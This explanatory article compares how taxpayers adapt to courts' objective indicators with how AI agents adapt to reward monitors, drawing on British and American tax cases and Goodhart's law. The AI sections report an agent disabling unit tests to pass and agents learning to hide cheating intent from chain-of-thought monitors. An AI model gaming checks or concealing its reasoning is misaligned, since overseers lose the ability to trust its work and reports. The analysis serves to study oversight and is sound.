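# Adaptation to objective indicators: how taxpayers and trained agents avoid telltale features

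## Judging purpose from observable features

An objective indicator is an observable feature of a transaction or other behaviour from which an outsider infers a purpose they cannot see. Tax courts use such indicators to decide whether a taxpayer arranged a transaction to do business or to avoid tax. Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) systems use them to decide whether a system has done its task or cheated on it. Once an indicator leads to a penalty, such as more tax for the taxpayer or a lower training score for the AI system, removing the feature may be much easier than giving up the conduct behind it. Both fields then face the problem of whether the indicator is still evidence of purpose.

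Outsiders learn little about people's purpose by asking them. American courts often apply a two-part test, described in the Internal Revenue Service guide *Judicial Doctrines Used to Combat ATS*. Under this test, a court may disregard a transaction if the taxpayer had no motive except tax benefits and the transaction changed nothing of economic substance. The first part is subjective, and the person who knows the motive is also the person who will owe the tax. Honest and dishonest taxpayers will both say they had business reasons. Judges therefore give weight to evidence they can check, such as dates, payments and what a company did between its creation and its end.

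### A company that lasted six days

American lawyers usually trace this approach to the US Supreme Court's decision in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned all the stock of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares of Monitor Securities Corporation. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the proceeds. If United had given her the shares directly, they would have counted as a dividend and she would have owed much more tax. But the Revenue Act of 1928 did not tax a shareholder on receiving stock under a corporate "reorganization", which it defined to include a transfer of assets from one company to another under the same owner's control.

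On 18 September 1928 Gregory had a new company, Averill Corporation, set up in Delaware. Three days later United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all of its own stock to Gregory. On 24 September Averill dissolved and distributed its only assets, the Monitor shares, to her. She sold them immediately for $133,333.33, deducted a cost of $57,325.45 and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88. Averill never did any other business, and nobody had intended it to.

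The Board of Tax Appeals, which heard the dispute first, sided with Gregory, who had met each element of the definition. The Second Circuit reversed the Board in *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), reasoning that facts could fit the dictionary meaning of every term in the statute and still fall outside what Congress meant to cover.

The Supreme Court affirmed. The justices accepted that a taxpayer may reduce or avoid tax by any means the law permits, and that a genuine reorganization would have stood whatever Gregory's reasons for it. They put her motive aside, looked at "what actually occurred", and found an operation "having no business or corporate purpose". Setting aside her motive is consistent with deciding the case on a lack of purpose if "purpose" here refers to the operation and not to her state of mind. The company existed for six days, held one asset and passed it on, and the justices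 thought this visible history was open to only one interpretation.

A later taxpayer could change nearly every fact in that history. Averill could have lasted two years or owned a small shop. These changes might not have saved Gregory, because the Court set no minimum lifespan and asked whether the plan had any relation to the business of either company. But an adviser can still learn from the opinion which facts looked bad.

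Three such features recur in tax cases. An arrangement is artificial when its steps have no explanation apart from the tax result, as with Averill's brief existence. It is circular when money or assets return to where they began, so that no one's economic position has changed; the Internal Revenue Service has issued several rulings that disregard circular cash flows. It lacks economic substance (or commercial substance) when the taxpayer's economic position has not really changed apart from the tax effect. Courts have found economic substance lacking even where the taxpayer ran some risk and might have made some profit, if both were trivial next to the tax benefit.

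### Agents, rewards and monitors

An AI agent is a system that acts in steps, such as opening files, editing them and running commands. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The agent attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training software adjusts the agent's internal settings to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. After enough rounds, the agent's behaviour fits whatever the procedure scores, which can differ from what the developers want. Exploiting a flaw in the scoring to earn a high reward is called reward hacking.

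Programming tasks give the clearest examples. Programmers check their work with unit tests, short programs that each verify one part of a larger program. In the experiments of OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), agents received partly written programs with instructions to make all the unit tests pass, which they could do honestly by writing the missing code. One agent instead added a few lines to a file that controls the testing software, so that the software skipped every test. No test failed, but the program was still unfinished.

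The researchers could see what had happened because the agent was a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it acts or answers. In its chain of thought, the agent described a plan to skip all the tests, which it then carried out. A monitor is a model or rule that reads an agent's reasoning or actions and flags suspected misconduct. The monitor here was GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, given a simple prompt. It caught far more cheating when it could read the reasoning along with the actions than when it saw only the actions. OpenAI expects that gap to widen as agents do more complicated work, because a deliberate fault in 10,000 lines of new code is much harder to find than a sentence describing the plan to put it there.

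In this literature, "intent" means what a model's written reasoning shows about the action it is going to take. Using the term doesn't require a view on whether a model has a mind.

A chain of thought is also a kind of stated purpose, which courts distrust as evidence, but it is perhaps more like an internal memo that a tax inspector finds in a company's files. The memo is useful evidence because its writer gained nothing by wording it differently. Training can give an agent a reason to word its reasoning differently. OpenAI found that agents penalised for incriminating reasoning can learn to hide their intent and keep cheating.

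### Adaptation and compliance

A taxpayer or trained agent penalized for an indicator can comply by giving up the conduct, or adapt by keeping the conduct and changing the indicator. A taxpayer might comply by paying the tax on the dividend, or adapt by keeping the company for two years instead of six days before dissolving it. An agent might comply by writing the missing code, or adapt by disabling the tests without mentioning this in its reasoning. The indicator disappears in either case, so its disappearance alone does not show which response occurred.

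When a monitor flags fewer runs, the agent may be cheating less or the monitor may be missing a larger share of the cheating, and developers can't tell which from the flag count alone. Ignoring false alarms, the number of flagged runs equals the number of runs with cheating multiplied by the monitor's recall, the share of those runs that it flags. Suppose an agent cheats in 50 runs out of 1,000 and recall is 80%, so the monitor flags 40. The developers then start to penalise flagged runs, and some weeks later the monitor flags 4. The agent may now cheat in 5 runs with recall still at 80%, or it may still cheat in 50 with recall down to 8%. Cheating in 20 runs with recall of 20% would also produce 4 flags.

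A second source of evidence will show whether taxpayers or agents have changed their behavior or only removed the telltale feature, provided the penalty has not affected that source too. Engineers can read a sample of the agent's code edits by hand, and tax inspectors can audit a random sample of all returns. Both methods are slow and expensive, which is much of why people use indicators.

The line between adaptation and compliance is also less sharp in tax than in programming, where the missing code either works or does not. A taxpayer in Gregory's position might move a real trade into the new company, hire people and run it for a decade. At some point the taxpayer would have reorganised a business, and on the Supreme Court's reasoning a wish to save tax would not change that. An indicator that is hard enough to fake can therefore lead people to do what it is meant to indicate, whatever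 their reasons.

### Goodhart's law

The general problem is usually called Goodhart's law, a name that comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, put the idea in a footnote to a 1975 paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference, reprinted as Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) gives the wording that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The better-known version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is a later rewording that *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern.

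The events behind the footnote fit the slogan only loosely. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that he and his colleagues had estimated how much money the British public would hold at given levels of income and interest rates, and that the relationship looked stable. The Bank used this as one argument for replacing direct limits on lending with control through interest rates, a change made in 1971. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, which includes interest-bearing deposits. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the change of regime, which made banks compete so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. The relationship stayed stable for a narrower measure of money. Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries, the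 relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen to watch.

Nobody in this case was trying to fool the Bank of England, and the regularity did not fail everywhere at once. Goodhart's own 1997 paraphrase drops the words "tend to" and has the regularity collapse. This changes the claim from a measure losing some of its information under pressure to losing all of it, and people often confuse the two.

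The case for the weaker claim is good. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) model people who differ in what they would do if no one were judging them (their natural action) and in how easily they can improve on it for show (their gaming ability). An observer sees only the resulting action. As the stakes rise, that action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action, which is what the observer wants to know.

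Even a partial loss is sometimes avoidable. In the simplest version of Hennessy and Goodhart's model, a lender predicts how well applicants will repay from a figure they report, giving it a weight β. An applicant can inflate the figure by a, at a cost of ca²/2, and gains βa in predicted score. The best choice is a = β/c, which raises the score by β²/c. Since this is the same for every applicant, a lender who knows c can subtract β²/c from every score and recover the prediction that honest figures would have given. The applicants still spend β²/(2c) each on manipulation that gains them nothing. The result depends on everyone facing the same, known cost, whereas the trouble in Frankel and Kartik's model arises because people differ in that cost. It also depends on a figure that people can inflate by degrees, so a court could not make a similar correction if every taxpayer deleted the circular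 payment.

Higher stakes can even improve a measure. In *Stakes and Signals*, Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) compare similar Brazilian students who took the same standardized test either as a low-stakes check on schools or as an entrance exam for the country's top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider on the entrance exam, which fits with wealthier students preparing for it. But the entrance exam scores predicted college outcomes better, perhaps because preparing for a test teaches something useful at college. Learning to conceal a tax motive seems to have no equivalent benefit.

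Mathematical work on the law distinguishes whether the measure still tracks the goal from whether the goal itself improves. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes a weak law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, and a strong law, under which it does harm. Which one holds depends on the discrepancy between measure and goal, particularly how often it takes extreme values. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign case, in which goal and discrepancy are independent and normally distributed, and the goal has twice the variance. Among cases that score above a high threshold m, the goal then averages about two-thirds of m, so it keeps rising with the threshold. The correlation between measure and goal within that group shrinks towards zero, reaching it only in the limit. When the discrepancy takes extreme values often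 enough, it accounts for most of the highest scores, and in one of their examples the expected goal falls to its minimum as the threshold rises.

So the claim of total loss does not hold in general, and the claim of partial loss holds often but not always. It is less clear how much this should reassure a court or an AI developer. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that nobody is working against the measure, but a taxpayer with a good adviser is working against it. The features that courts and monitors look for are also often either present or absent, like a payment that returns to its sender or an explicit mention of a hack, and someone who knows about such a feature can remove it entirely. Can a fixed indicator remain useful when people can do this, and if so, under what conditions?

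## Circular and prearranged steps, and conditions inserted to break the pattern

British courts have dealt with one such feature, a prearranged series of steps that leaves the taxpayer where they started, for more than forty years. The House of Lords, the UK's highest court until 2009, first took a broad approach to it in 1981. Scheme designers then began adding features to break the pattern, and the judges had to decide how to treat them. Meanwhile, some taxpayers whose payments plainly went in a circle won their cases.

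### Two loans that cancelled out

W. T. Ramsay Ltd, a farming company, made a taxable gain of £187,977 when it sold its farm in 1973. To avoid the tax, it bought a ready-made scheme from a specialist firm. A customer of such a firm only had to state the gain, and the firm filled in figures that would produce a matching loss.

The law report at uniset.ca sets out the steps. Ramsay paid about £185,000 for 68 shares in a new investment company and made it two loans of £218,750 each, both at 11% interest. Soon afterwards, as the loan agreement allowed, Ramsay cut the rate on the first loan to zero and raised the second to 22%. The company still owed the same total interest, but the second loan was now worth far more than Ramsay had lent. According to vLex's *W.T. Ramsay Ltd v Commissioners of Inland Revenue*, Ramsay sold it for £391,481, a profit of £172,731. Ramsay hoped this profit was exempt,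 because an original lender normally owed no tax on selling a debt. But the investment company now had to pay £394,673 on a loan of £218,750, so its shares lost most of their value. Ramsay disposed of them and claimed a loss of roughly £170,000 against the gain on the farm.

In *Ramsay (W T) Ltd v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (1981), Lord Wilberforce compared the two assets to particles with opposite charges, which exist briefly and then cancel out. A finance house lent the money and automatically got it back at the end. Apart from fees and expenses, the taxpayer's financial position was the same at the end as at the start.

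Ramsay's lawyers relied on a 1936 decision, *Duke of Westminster*, which required courts to accept a genuine document for what it legally was, and nobody claimed that these loans and shares were fakes. Lord Wilberforce kept that rule but held that it did not oblige a judge to look at each document "in blinkers". If the parties meant several steps to work together, the judge could treat them as one composite transaction. Ramsay's transaction as a whole had produced neither a gain nor a loss, and the tax applied to gains, not to "arithmetical differences". In an appeal heard with Ramsay's, a Mr Rawling had claimed a loss of £312,470 from a scheme that changed his financial position by £370 at most.

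The Lords could have decided both cases more narrowly, since they also found that Ramsay's profit on the second loan was taxable in any event, but later courts took up the broad ground. Rawling had a contractual duty to complete every step, while Ramsay had only an expectation that the steps would follow. Lord Wilberforce thought an expectation was enough if there was no likelihood in practice that the parties would stop halfway, so a scheme's designer could not defeat the principle just by leaving the obligation out of the contract.

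### How certain must the later steps be?

*Furniss (Inspector of Taxes) v D.E.R Dawson* (1984) raised the question of whether it mattered that the steps were circular or that they were prearranged. The Dawsons wanted to sell their shares in a family company to Wood Bastow. They first exchanged them for shares in another company, Greenjacket, which then sold the family company's shares to Wood Bastow for cash. The exchange deferred the tax, which a direct sale would not have done. The steps did not cancel out, because Wood Bastow ended up with the business and Greenjacket with the money.

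The Court of Appeal had confined *Ramsay* to self-cancelling schemes, but the House of Lords reversed its decision. If the Lords had agreed, a planner could have avoided the principle by using steps that did not fully cancel out. Lord Brightman, who gave the main speech, set two conditions. There must be a preordained series of transactions, and it must contain steps inserted with no business purpose apart from avoiding tax. Where both conditions are met, the judge applies the tax law to the end result, which in this case was a sale by the Dawsons to Wood Bastow.

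The Lords then defined "preordained" in *Craven v White* (1988). The owners of Q Ltd were discussing a merger with one business and a sale to another. The sale talks stalled, the merger talks resumed, and then the sale talks started again. The owners then exchanged their shares for shares in an Isle of Man company, which sold Q Ltd to the second business after more negotiation. The sequence looks just like the one in *Furniss*, but when the owners exchanged their shares, nobody knew whether a sale would follow.

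The owners won by three votes to two. The majority held that a series was preordained only if, when the intermediate step took place, there was "no practical likelihood" that the planned events would fail to follow. The series also had to have no purpose except saving tax, and the planned events had to happen. Lord Oliver added that the main terms of the final sale must already be settled, because a judge can't sensibly merge two transactions into one when the second has no known buyer or price.

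This seems a fair reading of what "one transaction" means. Scheme designers could also learn from it what to add. The doubt in *Craven v White* came from other businesses making their own decisions, but a designer can create doubt by writing an uncertain condition into a contract.

### A strike price of 90

Scottish Provident Institution, a life insurer, expected the tax rules on options over gilts (British government bonds) to change. A company owed no tax on money it received for selling such an option under the old rules, but its profits would be taxable and its losses deductible under the new ones. The insurer therefore wanted to receive money before the change and pay it back afterwards.

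A call option is a right to buy something at a fixed price, the strike price, in return for a premium. Taxation's *Tax avoidance* (2004) reports that when the gilts were priced at 100, Scottish Provident bought an option from Citibank over £100 million of them with a strike price of 90. It also sold Citibank an option over the same amount with a strike price of 70. The option with the lower strike price was worth more, so Citibank paid a net premium of £20 million, tax-free.

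Let P be the price of the gilts when the options can be exercised. If P is 90 or more, both sides exercise. Scottish Provident gains P − 90 on the option it bought and loses P − 70 on the one it sold, a net loss of 20 whatever P is. On £100 million of gilts this is £20 million, the same sum it had received, but it can deduct the payment as a loss. If P is between 70 and 90, Scottish Provident lets the option it bought lapse and loses only P − 70 on the other, leaving a real profit of 90 − P. If P is below 70, neither side exercises, and Scottish Provident keeps the whole £20 million.

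The taxpayer argued that the two options were separate transactions under the approach in *Craven v White*, because there was a small but real chance that the price would be below 90 and that only one option, or neither, would be exercised. According to the lower court's judgment, *Commissioners of Inland Revenue v The Scottish Provident Institution* (2003), the market had set the premiums and there was a small risk of an overall loss.

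The Lords found that the parties had deliberately chosen a strike of 90 to create an artificial risk that one option would be exercised without the other. The arithmetic supports this finding, since strikes of 80 and 60 would have moved roughly the same £20 million in each direction with less chance of a mismatch. The tax loss therefore did not depend on a strike of 90, and nobody had a commercial reason to choose it. Citibank, which would have borne the cost of a fall in price, had protected itself with a collateral agreement.

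In *Inland Revenue Commissioners v Scottish Provident Institution* (2004) the Lords called this a "commercially irrelevant contingency" and held that it did not break up the composite transaction. They judged the scheme as the parties intended it to work, ignoring the chance that it might not. Otherwise, they reasoned, anyone could defeat *Ramsay* by including a risk they were willing to take. On that view £20 million had come in and £20 million had gone out, so Scottish Provident had no loss to deduct.

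The Lords applied the test of business purpose to the added feature itself, so raising the chance of failure would not help a scheme pass. If they had instead ruled that a 5% chance was too small to count, the next scheme would have had a 6% chance.

Few cases show a designer's reasoning as openly as *Berry* (2009), a decision of the First-tier Tribunal, which hears British tax appeals at first instance. Mr Berry claimed a loss of £400,000 on a gilt strip, the separately sold right to a single payment from a gilt, which he said he had bought for £6.5 million and sold for £6.1 million. The buyer had also paid him £390,000 for an option to buy the strip, and the designers hoped this premium would not count as part of the sale price. They had been advised that, to stay on the safe side of *Craven v White*, the scheme needed a real possibility that the price would fall and leave the customer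 holding the strip. So they built in that risk, with an alleged probability of 7%. They appear to have relied on the lower court's decision in favour of Scottish Provident, which the Lords later reversed.

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, called the 7% risk meaningless, and the tribunal dismissed Berry's appeal. Everything had gone as the parties intended, and no real money ever reached him. But the tribunal accepted that a taxpayer who took a market position "at a real and significant risk to himself" might have separate transactions. That seems right, and adaptation becomes compliance at that point, because someone who may really lose money on gilts is to that extent investing in them.

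The reply in *Scottish Provident* requires a judge to have evidence of why a particular term is in the contract. There was plenty in these two cases, including option prices with no commercial explanation and legal advice about what the scheme needed. A more careful designer would choose a condition that some real business might also want, and would put less in writing.

### Bonus shares with a condition attached

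UBS and Deutsche Bank added a condition to qualify for a statutory exemption, whereas Scottish Provident had added one to avoid a judge-made doctrine. The Supreme Court, which had replaced the House of Lords, heard the two banks' appeals together in *UBS AG v Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2016).

An employee who receives shares as pay normally owes income tax on their value at once. This works badly if the employee may later have to forfeit the shares, for example after missing a performance target, because their value is then hard to determine. Parliament therefore taxed the employee when this restriction ended instead of on receipt, provided that it would end within five years. A further exemption removed this later charge in some cases, including where people unconnected with the company held most of the shares in the class, so shares that met both sets of conditions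 escaped both charges.

The banks' schemes aimed at that combination. A bank first decided who would get a bonus and how much. Instead of paying the employees, it put the money into a new offshore company and gave them shares in that company worth as much as their bonuses. The shares carried a short-lived restriction, triggered by an event that was unlikely but conceivable. When the participants couldn't control the event, a hedge would compensate the employees if it occurred. Once the restriction ended, the employees could exchange their shares for cash. UBS put £91.88 million into a Jersey company that was a few days old, and 426 employees took part. UK taxpayers who waited two years before cashing in could reduce their capital gains tax rate to 10%.

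I think most readers would agree that the hedge is clearer evidence than the low probability that the arrangement was contrived. An employer who makes shares forfeitable wants the employee to have something at stake, and the hedge removed that stake.

The banks still had a respectable textual argument. The definition of restricted shares did not mention commercial purpose, while a neighbouring chapter of the same Act expressly covered things done "otherwise than for genuine commercial purposes". Parliament evidently knew how to write such a test and had not put one here. But Lord Reed, with whom the other four justices agreed, read the definition in light of what the exemption was for, and held that a restriction counted only if it had a genuine business or commercial purpose. The banks' restrictions had none, so the employees owed income tax on the shares when they received them.

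In *Scottish Provident* in 2004, the Lords refused to let an artificial risk divide a transaction. The justices went further in 2016 and refused to accept an artificial restriction as a restriction at all, although it met the literal definition.

### Circular payments that survived

The five judges who decided *Scottish Provident* also decided *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance Ltd v Mawson (Inspector of Taxes)* (2004) on the same day, and this time the taxpayer won. Barclays Mercantile's business was buying equipment and leasing it to customers. On 31 December 1993 it bought a gas pipeline from the Irish state gas company, Bord Gáis Éireann (BGE), for about £91 million and leased it back for more than 31 years. As the owner, it claimed capital allowances, which are deductions for the falling value of business equipment.

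*Please, Re-Lease Me …!* (Miller, 2004) traces the money from Barclays Bank back to Barclays Bank. Barclays Mercantile paid BGE with funds from the bank, its parent. BGE deposited the £91 million with Barclays in the Isle of Man, through a Jersey trust, as security for the rent, and the Isle of Man company then deposited it with Barclays Bank. The tax authority complained that BGE held the money for "perhaps a millisecond". Two lower tribunals thought this defeated the tax claim. Mr Justice Park, in the High Court, said that normal leasing gives the customer cash to use, and concluded that Barclays Mercantile had really spent its money on a network of agreements and not on a pipeline.

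The Court of Appeal and the Lords both disagreed. The statute gave the allowance to a trader who spent capital on equipment for the purposes of the trade and owned the equipment as a result. Barclays Mercantile had spent the money, owned the pipeline and was in the leasing trade. These conditions concerned only the lessor, so what BGE did with the price afterwards did not affect them. The Lords described the source of the funds and the return deposit as "happenstance". They also rejected the idea that courts must always ignore steps without a commercial purpose, and described *Ramsay* as ordinary interpretation, in which a court decides what kind of transaction the statute is about and then checks whether the facts fit.

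VanderWolk (2005), in *The House of Lords and tax avoidance*, thought it extraordinary that the same judges applied the law so differently to Scottish Provident and Barclays Mercantile on the same day. The payments went in a circle in both cases, which gives the complaint some force, but the two companies had to show different things. Scottish Provident had to show that it had made a loss, and a circle of payments is good evidence that it hadn't. Barclays Mercantile had to show that it had bought a pipeline, which it had done even though the payments were circular.

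*Mawson* involved a working pipeline and a company whose ordinary trade was leasing. The scheme in *Mayes v HM Revenue & Customs* (2009) had much less commercial substance. It used life insurance policies, which Parliament taxed by formula. If the holder withdrew money from a policy in its early years, the formula deducted only one-twentieth of each premium for each year and treated the rest of the withdrawal as a gain. When the policy ended, a relief for the last owner could make up for the earlier overstatement of the gain.

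In March 2003 a Luxembourg company paid £375,000 into each policy in one group and £50,000 into each policy in another. It withdrew all of the money 24 days later. Under the formula, paying in a £375,000 premium and withdrawing it within a year produces a deemed gain of £356,250, although the company had only taken back its own money. The company was not subject to UK tax, so it owed nothing on the deemed gain. The policies then passed through a partnership to Mr Mayes, who cashed them in and claimed the relief against his income.

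Nobody disputed that the payment and withdrawal were planned, circular and made only to save tax, but Mrs Justice Proudman decided for Mayes. In her view, the statute taxed amounts that were "to be treated" as gains, regardless of real gains and losses, which could be very unfair to people who were not avoiding tax. She thought a court could not ignore real premiums and withdrawals without some sign in the Act that circular payments did not count. She also asked where HMRC would draw the line. A wife on a low tax rate might withdraw money from a policy and then give it to her husband, who would claim the relief, and it's hard to say which step a judge should disregard. The Court of Appeal upheld her decision in 2011.

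The judge may have read the statute correctly even if Mayes's win shows a defect in it. Legislators can amend a formula, or add a general anti-avoidance rule for abuses they did not foresee, as Parliament did in 2013.

### What the statute is about

Lord Hoffmann had suggested a dividing line in *MacNiven (Inspector of Taxes) v Westmoreland Investments Ltd* (2001). If a statute uses a commercial idea such as gain or loss, a judge can usually disregard steps that have no commercial purpose. But if it refers to a purely legal act, such as discharging a debt, doing the act is enough, whatever the reason. Both Court of Appeal judges who gave judgments in *Mawson* found this distinction hard to apply, and many statutory words could be classed as either commercial or legal.

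Under the surviving approach, which is less tidy but probably more useful, a judge first works out what the particular provision is meant to tax or relieve, then asks whether the facts, viewed realistically, fit that purpose. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Supreme Court said in *UBS* that some provisions focus on one specific transaction, so related transactions are unlikely to matter. The court gave *MacNiven* and *Mawson* as examples. Circularity is therefore strong evidence on some questions and almost none on others, and an adviser can't tell which from the payments alone.

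Recent decisions mostly follow this approach. *Watts v HMRC* (2025) concerned the same gilt strip relief as *Berry*, and a claimed loss of £1,349,600. Like the rule in *Mayes*, the relief used a formula, here the amount paid for the strip less the amount payable on its transfer. The Court of Appeal decided against the taxpayer. Ross Martin's *Fragmented consideration cannot create tax losses* explains that the judges read the items in the formula according to its purpose, which was to relieve real economic losses. The sale price therefore included everything the buyer had to pay to acquire the strip, according to Casemine's commentary on the case. *Watts* differs from *Mayes* because of the opening words of the two provisions. The gilt strip relief is given to a person who "sustains a loss", while the rule in *Mayes* taxes notional gains created by the Act.

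In *Elborne v HMRC* the Court of Appeal upheld an inheritance tax scheme dating from 2003. Solicitors Journal's *Elborne v HMRC* reports that the judges found HMRC's *Ramsay* argument too general and not tied to the statutory language. But in *Altrad Services v HMRC* (2024), mentioned in Tax Journal's *When Ramsay does not rescue HMRC*, the Court of Appeal used *Ramsay* to overturn a lower tribunal's decision on capital allowances. A taxpayer's win under one capital allowances provision therefore does not mean that circular schemes are safe whenever they claim capital allowances.

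The Supreme Court divided over when and how to apply the *Ramsay* principle in *Royal Bank of Canada v HMRC* (2025), and Mondaq's *RBC from the island of literal interpretation to the continental shelf* criticises the decision for leaving the law unclear. The justices were unanimous in *HFFX LLP v HMRC*, decided in June 2026, about a partnership that had channelled profits to its partners indirectly. According to Ten Old Square's *Supreme Court gives judgement in HFFX LLP v HMRC* (2026), they held that a partner's right to share in profits is a "determinate legal concept" that did not cover these payments. They still held that the "Special Capital" the partners received was taxable as income, even though the arrangements had a commercial purpose as well as a tax one.

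## Adding real profit and a business reason to a tax-driven transaction

Under the economic substance doctrine, which American judges developed from *Gregory v. Helvering*, a transaction that could never have made a profit before tax risks losing its tax benefits. Scheme designers in the United States therefore often add some profit. Unlike the risk in *Scottish Provident*, this profit may be real, so a judge who wants to disregard it has to find that it was too small or that it came from another transaction.

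### Two tests and how courts combined them

Judges look for a business purpose under the doctrine's subjective test and for a real change in the taxpayer's economic position, often a reasonable prospect of profit, under its objective test.

Appeals courts disagreed for decades about how to combine the profit and purpose tests, according to the U.S. Tax Court's opinion in *Patel v. Commr*. Some, including the Fifth Circuit, upheld a transaction only if it passed both. Others upheld it if it passed either one, and a third group treated profit and purpose as two factors among several. A designer could add whichever feature was easier to add where one test was enough, but needed both where a court required both. Even then, documenting a business purpose might take only a few pages.

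Profit before tax is also a rather odd thing to look for. In *Sacks v. Commissioner* (1995), the Ninth Circuit upheld tax credits for solar water heaters that would have lost money without them, because Congress had created the credits to get people to buy unprofitable solar equipment. O'Reilly, in *Economics and Economic Substance*, goes further and argues that the profit test has no basis in economics. In O'Reilly's view, a deal that is profitable only after tax is not necessarily wasteful, and the test seems to have been derived from deals that people already disliked. If that is right, profit is mainly an indicator of something else, so taxpayers can adapt to it more easily than to a requirement that mattered for its own sake.

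### A profit made of Dutch tax

The computer maker Compaq had a taxable capital gain of about $232 million in 1992 and wanted a loss to offset it. On 16 September it bought 10 million American depositary receipts (certificates that trade in the US and represent foreign shares) in Royal Dutch Petroleum. The price of about $887.6 million included the right to a dividend that Royal Dutch had already declared. Within little more than an hour, Compaq sold them all back without that right for about $868.4 million.

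The Dutch government withheld 15% of the $22.55 million dividend, or $3.38 million, and Compaq received $19.16 million, almost exactly as much as the price had dropped. Trading costs left Compaq with $1.49 million less cash before US tax. But the US gives companies a credit for foreign tax they have paid, and Compaq could use its capital loss of $20.65 million against its gain. At the 34% rate at the time, the dividend added $7.67 million to its US tax, the loss took off $7.02 million and the credit took off $3.38 million. In total, Compaq spent $1.49 million on the transaction and cut its US tax bill by about $2.7 million.

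The Tax Court ruled against Compaq in 1999. It compared the dividend Compaq received with its capital loss and found that the trade could not have made money before US tax.

The Fifth Circuit reversed the decision in *Compaq Computer Corp. v. Commissioner* (2001). The judges thought it inconsistent to count the Dutch tax as a cost while ignoring the US credit for it. They subtracted the $20.65 million loss from the full $22.55 million dividend and found a pre-tax profit of about $1.9 million. The Eighth Circuit had taken the same view of similar trades six months earlier, in *IES Industries v. United States* (2001), and ordered judgment for the taxpayer.

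The principle behind these decisions is reasonable. Paying income tax on its profits doesn't make a business unprofitable, and it's not obvious why a Dutch income tax should be different. But the $1.9 million profit was the $3.38 million of Dutch tax less the trading costs. Without any taxes, the share price would presumably have dropped by about the whole dividend, and the trade would have lost money. The appeal court's method of counting produced the profit, so Compaq did not need to add any to the deal.

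Congress had already addressed such quick trades in 1997 by denying the credit to anyone who held the shares for 15 days or less around the dividend date. Days when the holder was protected against a fall in price don't count, so a taxpayer who wants the credit now has to bear more than two weeks of market risk. In a 2015 case about Bank of New York Mellon, the Second Circuit also declined to follow the two decisions and treated foreign tax as a cost.

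### Adding Treasury bills

If a tax scheme earns nothing, its designer can add an investment that earns a profit. Suppose a scheme saves a company $10 million in tax, costs $1 million in fees and earns nothing, so it loses $1 million before tax. The designer has the company put Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government, into the scheme's partnership for a year at 4% interest. With B million dollars of bills, the profit before tax is (0.04B − 1) million dollars.

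The scheme breaks even with $25 million of bills. With $50 million, the interest is $2 million and the profit is $1 million, so the scheme passes a test that requires only some profit. But the profit is only 10% of the tax saving, and many judges would have called that trivial. In *Sheldon v. Commissioner* (1990), a dispute about Treasury bills bought with borrowed money, the Tax Court described the possible gain as "infinitesimally nominal" next to the deductions. The designer can raise the percentage by buying more bills. With $150 million, the interest is $6 million and the profit is $5 million, or 50% of the tax saving. Each further $25 million adds ten percentage points.

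These additions cost almost nothing if the company would have held the bills anyway. Large companies often keep spare cash in Treasury bills, and such a company only has to move them into the partnership. It would have earned the same $6 million without the scheme. The scheme still costs the company $1 million in fees and saves it $10 million in tax, but the partnership's accounts now show a substantial profit.

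A company with no spare cash would have to borrow to buy the bills. If it borrows $150 million at 4.5%, it pays $6.75 million in interest to earn $6 million, so holding the bills costs it $750,000 a year. That's still cheap for a tax saving of $10 million. If a judge counted the loan as part of the transaction, the interest would turn the scheme's $5 million profit into a loss of $1.75 million, so the designer would have another company in the group borrow the money.

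So the result depends on what counts as "the transaction". The company made $5 million if the transaction includes the bills, but if they are a separate investment held in the same partnership, the tax scheme lost $1 million, however many bills the company bought. A tax scheme and a real profit can also be combined without any planning, when a company doing a profitable deal notices a way to save tax within it. Joseph Bankman, a tax scholar at Stanford, observed in *The Economic Substance Doctrine* (2000) that courts could treat the same aggressive tax play differently depending on the transactions around it.

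By then, the market had moved towards schemes that made such additions easy. *Where Ethics Merge with Substantive Law* (Delaney, 2005) cites an earlier estimate by Bankman that companies were putting tens of billions of dollars a year into tax shelters. These shelters were more likely than those of the 1980s to use financial instruments, which a designer can buy in whatever quantity the scheme needs.

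### Coltec and the step that produced the benefit

In *Coltec Industries v. United States* (2006), the Federal Circuit had to decide whether to assess a whole deal or only one part of it. Coltec, a manufacturer, had a gain of about $241 million in 1996. Its subsidiary Garlock faced many asbestos claims. Garlock gave another subsidiary, Garrison, a $375 million promissory note from elsewhere in the group. In return, Garrison issued shares to Garlock, took over Garlock's asbestos liabilities and began to manage the claims.

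Garlock then sold its Garrison shares to two banks for $500,000. The price was low because Garrison's liabilities offset the value of the note. But for tax purposes the cost of the shares included the note, and the rules of the time did not reduce that cost by liabilities that were still uncertain. Coltec therefore claimed a loss of about $379 million, although the group as a whole had suffered no such loss.

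Coltec said that one specialist company could handle the asbestos claims better, and that the new structure would help protect the parent company from claimants. These were plausible business reasons for a group facing such claims, and the trial judge ruled for Coltec. She also doubted that courts could apply the doctrine to a taxpayer who had complied with the tax code.

The Federal Circuit accepted that Coltec had met the literal terms of the code but still ruled against it. The judges examined the transaction that produced the tax benefit, in which Garrison assumed the liabilities in exchange for the note. Garrison could have managed the claims without assuming the liabilities, and moving the liabilities from one subsidiary to another did not bind the claimants. The business reasons therefore explained the arrangement in general but not the step that produced the loss.

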